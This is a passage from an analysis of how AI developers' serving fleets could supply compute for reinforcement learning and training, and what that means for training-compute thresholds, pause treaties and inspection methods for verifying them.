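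Interruptions also do little damage. Attempts don't depend on one another, so if a chip fails or has to return to serving, another chip can take over its attempts while the rest keep running. *RLBoost* (2025) describes a system that updates the model on a reserved cluster and generates attempts on rented GPUs that the cloud company can take back at any time. The system collects each attempt word by word, so little is lost when the company reclaims a GPU.

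Distance matters little because the generating chips send back only text and other small records. The largest transfer is the new set of weights, which can be compressed. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95% of the weights in their models did not change from one update to the next. By sending only the changes, they could update the serving GPUs in less than 20 seconds over a 20-gigabit connection.

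The same method should work for much larger models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would take 80 seconds to send over a 200-gigabit connection. If only 5% of the parameters changed, and each change took six bytes including its position, the update would take 12 seconds. Epoch AI's design for pretraining across 23 sites needs connections 30,000 times as fast as this one.

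In Gao and colleagues' tests, training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast when it borrowed GPUs from a serving system, and the service still met its latency limits. The gain came largely from having more chips. The larger model had 48 GPUs of its own and could borrow time on up to 64 more. The tests were small, and training a frontier model would take thousands of times as many chips.

### How much rollouts add to the reserve

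If generation takes 70% of the chip time, a run needs about 2.3 chips generating attempts for every chip updating the model. Only the updating chips need the fast links of a training cluster. If all of Fairwater Atlanta's 388,000 H100e were updating a model, another 900,000 H100e elsewhere could generate attempts for it, which is slightly more than OpenAI's serving fleet. The size of the largest cluster therefore limits reinforcement learning much less than it limits pretraining.

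The ratio is uncertain because it comes from small models and because better scheduling would remove some of the waiting. But it is close to the ratio in Gao and colleagues' test with the larger model, where up to 80 GPUs generated attempts and 32 updated the model.

Generating rollouts also avoids most of the deductions that reduce the usable capacity of a pooled pretraining run. Sites can take part without special network links, chips of different generations can work side by side, and a failure interrupts only a few rollouts. The main remaining limit is how much capacity is left after serving users.

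Suppose OpenAI devoted 388,000 H100e of its research chips, the capacity of Fairwater Atlanta, to one reinforcement learning run at the end of 2025. If its serving chips were free 18% of the time, as DeepSeek's were, the spare hours would add the equivalent of 160,000 H100e and make the run 41% larger. With the lowest share in the table above, the run would be 17% larger, and with the highest, 92% larger. At 10% utilization, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, the extra 160,000 H100e would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

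Anthropic's reserve is probably smaller. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that less than a third of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. The 45% serving share estimated earlier therefore looks too high. A third of 2 million H100e is about 0.67 million, and 18% of that is 120,000.

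More generating capacity doesn't always make a run faster or better. In one test with the smaller model, adding GPUs cut the average generation phase only from 607 seconds to 435. Extra chips can't do much to shorten the longest attempts, and the model may learn little more from very large batches than from smaller ones. If generation runs too far ahead of updating, the model also learns from attempts by an outdated version of itself. DeepSeek served its models in number formats consistent with those used in training, but a developer that serves 4-bit versions might have to generate attempts with a more precise version, which would need more memory.

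### Why pretraining gains less

Pretraining has no large inference stage that a developer can move to distant chips, and its chips have to keep exchanging results. Sending only the changed weights doesn't solve this, because in ordinary pretraining nearly all the weights change at every training step.

A developer could pretrain on serving chips at night, as Anthropic may have done at Project Rainier. This would work best at large sites where many serving chips share a fast network. Chips scattered across smaller sites are better suited to rollouts or to generating synthetic text for a later pretraining run.

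The value of the night reserve therefore depends on how much of a model's training compute goes to reinforcement learning. If the share is 20%, making that part 41% larger increases the total by 8%. If the share is half, the total grows by about 20%.

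## What the serving reserve means for forecasts and for limits on training

A forecast based only on the largest training site will be somewhat too low. In the middle case for the end of 2025, research chips and freed serving chips at OpenAI's four largest known sites together had 1.9 times the capacity of Fairwater Atlanta, the largest single site OpenAI could use. The record for the largest site was doubling about every seven months, so a forecast based on Fairwater Atlanta alone would have been about half a year behind.

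The consequences for rules can be larger. A rule that closed OpenAI's training clusters but let it keep serving users would have left 0.87 million H100e running, and nearly all of those chips can also train models. The effect depends on the size of run the rule is meant to prevent. A training run on those chips could pass the legal thresholds in hours or days, but one as large as the biggest known runs would probably take weeks or months.

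### Time to the legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. A draft treaty, described below, would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

The table shows how long OpenAI's serving fleet at the end of 2025 would have taken to reach each figure. The ceiling is about 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second, and the middle and low cases apply the deductions worked out earlier.

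| Capacity used | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving fleet, ceiling | 39 minutes | 6.5 hours | 2.7 days | 13 days |
| Serving fleet, middle case | 2.5 hours | 25 hours | 10 days | 52 days |
| Serving fleet, low case | 15 hours | 6.4 days | 64 days | 10 months |
| All of Fairwater Atlanta | 1.5 hours | 15 hours | 6 days | 31 days |

These times leave out preparation, such as linking sites and testing the software. At its ceiling, the fleet projected for the end of 2026 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 20 hours.

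All three laws allow training past their thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 exceeded the EU's threshold and that GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 exceeded California's. The laws impose duties such as assessing risks, publishing safety practices and reporting serious incidents, so a fast run mainly reduces the time regulators have to respond. The AI Act gives a company up to two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model passes the threshold, or after the company learns that it will. At its ceiling, OpenAI's fleet could perform 52 times the threshold's computation in two weeks, or 13 times in the middle case. A company that planned such a run would have to notify the Commission sooner, but the Commission depends on the company to do so.

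The EU and California both count more than pretraining compute toward their thresholds. The AI Act's total includes generating synthetic data, and California's includes reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning. Work done on serving chips when demand is low can therefore push a model over a threshold. OpenAI's spare night capacity could add about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning in 90 days, which is 2.5 times California's threshold.

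The state thresholds may not last. LawAI describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a federal bill whose Republican sponsor had spent months seeking a Democratic partner for a bill that would override state AI laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, and argues that disclosure alone is no longer enough.

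A company can also use its serving fleet to make a finished model more capable, by giving the model more computing for each answer. Thresholds based on training don't count this computing. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that rapid growth in this practice could derail regulation based on training compute. The size of the serving fleet would then matter even if no company used it for training.

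### Pauses and caps that let companies keep serving users

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models beyond 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100e would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

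Existing services such as ChatGPT could continue under this treaty. Inspectors would check that the chips were not training anything prohibited, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't verify.

Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that a country could leave the treaty and start training before others could stop it. They call the time this would take "breakout time". If countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. If serving fleets keep running, the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP provides almost no delay. A single serving site with 50,000 H100e could pass that limit in 11 hours at 25% utilization.

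But Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, so a violator would probably need a much larger run to train a dangerous one. A run the size of Grok 4's would take OpenAI's fleet two weeks in the ceiling case and seven and a half weeks in the middle case. Whether that is long enough to stop it depends on how quickly other countries notice and act. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough, and they doubt that a longer breakout time would justify shutting off every AI chip.

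In 2026, interest in slowing AI development spread to AI developers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that workers at these companies had asked the US government in a July statement to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. IFP has since recommended that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

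Some of the proposals that followed would enlarge the serving fleet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. The remaining 5% could go to making models more capable. A stricter version, intended as a temporary pause, would raise the customer share to 100% and require companies to leave idle any chips that customers didn't need.

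For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the 70% rule would have meant a serving fleet of 1.2 million H100e, 40% larger than the actual one. The 5% share would have been 87,000 H100e. If OpenAI had used all of it for one run, it could have performed 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 25% utilization, more than three times California's threshold. Under the same assumptions, 5% of the 5.6 million H100e projected for the end of 2026 could perform 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The rule would slow research without preventing large runs, though a company that did one would have to give up nearly all its other capabilities research.

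The AI Futures Project also identifies a loophole in which a company sells computing to an outside firm that generates rollouts or synthetic data, then buys back the results for training. The proposal would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data, and auditors with extensive internal access would check that "external inference" was genuine. A regulator would also have to decide whether the 70% requirement applies at every moment or on average. An average would let a company train on some of its serving chips at night, as Anthropic has done, if it devoted a large enough share to serving during the day.

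Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors slowing down but opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for slower gains in capability so that work on risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. Under this limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic has also delayed its next model by six weeks.

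A waiting period restricts what a company does with a model, not how many chips it uses for serving or training. Customers could use the new model while the company's researchers were still barred from using it for capabilities research. The chips would do the same kind of work for either use, so auditors would need to examine what people used the model for.

### What inspectors would measure

Serving and training consist mostly of the same basic arithmetic, so inspectors need evidence beyond the arithmetic to tell them apart. The table draws mainly on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025).

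| What inspectors check | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data traffic between servers | Training normally needs much more than serving | Newer training methods need less |
| Power use and other external readings | Inspectors can compare them with readings from approved work | A company could slow its training to imitate serving |
| Model weights saved from chip memory | They show which model a chip was running or training | The chips need secure built-in software |
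| A repeat of some declared work | The results should match the company's records | It requires access to secret code and models |
| The code itself | It shows directly what the chips are doing | Companies and governments guard it closely |

Limits on data traffic between chips may be the most practical option in the near term. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting each chip communicate quickly with a small group, such as 128, and only slowly with the rest. The group could still answer users' text requests, though the limits might interfere with requests involving images and video. Inspectors could enforce the limits with networking equipment, site visits and cameras, without seeing any code.

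Such a limit would greatly lengthen breakout time. At 25% utilization, a group of 128 H100s would need about six months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, five years to reach 10²⁵ and 50 years to reach 10²⁶. A group of 128 GB200s would be 2.5 times as fast. These times hold only if groups can't usefully work together, which is becoming less certain. The training method that Google tested on separate groups of chips needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, so the limits would have to be very strict. Scher and colleagues' treaty would restrict research on such training methods.

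Inspectors could also add up all the work a company declares and check whether enough chip time is left over for a prohibited run. This requires great precision with a large fleet. If inspectors accounted for 99% of what OpenAI's serving fleet could do in 90 days, the remaining 1% would be 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the ceiling, more than three times the EU's threshold. To bring the gap below 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have to account for 99.7%. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory, which makes it harder to match the declared work to the work done.

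In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes detecting large training runs through random sampling. Each chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the company would have to show which training run had produced the weights. To have a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days, inspectors would need to check 60 chips a year from a stock of 100,000, compared with 771 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

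A sudden run on a whole fleet would be easy to detect this way because it would involve so many chips. After 2.7 days, about 24% of OpenAI's chips would have saved at least one fingerprint, so a random sample of ten would include at least one of them 93% of the time. But the run might be over before anyone inspected the chips. Shavit suggests catching runs earlier by setting a lower target and sampling chips continuously. The method also treats ordinary serving as a relatively simple case, since inspectors can check a serving model's saved weights in much the same way.

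Reinforcement learning rollouts are harder to police than pretraining, because generating them is so similar to serving users and needs little communication between chips. Limits on traffic between chips could therefore prevent pretraining but still allow much of the computation for reinforcement learning. Inspectors would have to establish who received the output and whether any of it was used for training.

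*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent forms of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The technical methods need substantial research before governments can rely on them, while whistleblower programs could start much sooner. The paper focuses on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A three-day run on half a million chips would use as much chip time, but staff would have much less time to report it.

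### Whether a sudden diversion is plausible

OpenAI could pass the legal thresholds without shutting down its service, a step customers would notice immediately. At 25% utilization, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take 26,000 H100e, or 3% of the serving fleet at the end of 2025. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 15%, slightly less than the share DeepSeek's figures suggest is free over a typical day. Customers might not notice a small reduction, since many already run into usage limits. But a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly where the trend puts the largest run in late 2026, would take 1.3 million H100e for 90 days. That is about half of OpenAI's projected serving fleet at the end of that year, so customers would almost certainly notice.

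Cost also matters much more for a long run than for a short one. Stopping all service for 2.7 days would cost OpenAI about $150 million in revenue, compared with $5 billion for 90 days, and some customers would not return after a long shutdown. A company in a hurry would probably use its research chips first, because that would not reduce revenue. It would need the serving fleet mainly if those chips were already busy or a rule had closed the sites that housed them.

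There is less public evidence about contracts, because developers don't publish how much of their capacity they have promised to customers. Arrangements with cloud companies do impose some limits, such as on the chips Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models. But OpenAI could restrict its free service, which uses about half of the fleet, without breaking agreements with business customers.

A more fundamental objection is that one large run may not matter much. In 2024, final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days if other research continued. He thinks the model slightly understates the delay. Using the AI Futures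 Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that such a wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with a model only slightly behind the newest one.

These results come from versions of the same model, so they don't confirm each other. Better algorithms also reduce the importance of any fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP could match one of 10²⁶ FLOP from about two years earlier.

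If experiments matter more than single runs, the serving fleet could still speed up progress. Using the whole fleet for experiments at the end of 2025 would have roughly doubled OpenAI's research compute. Separate experiments don't need fast links between sites, and a limit on the size of each run wouldn't prevent them.
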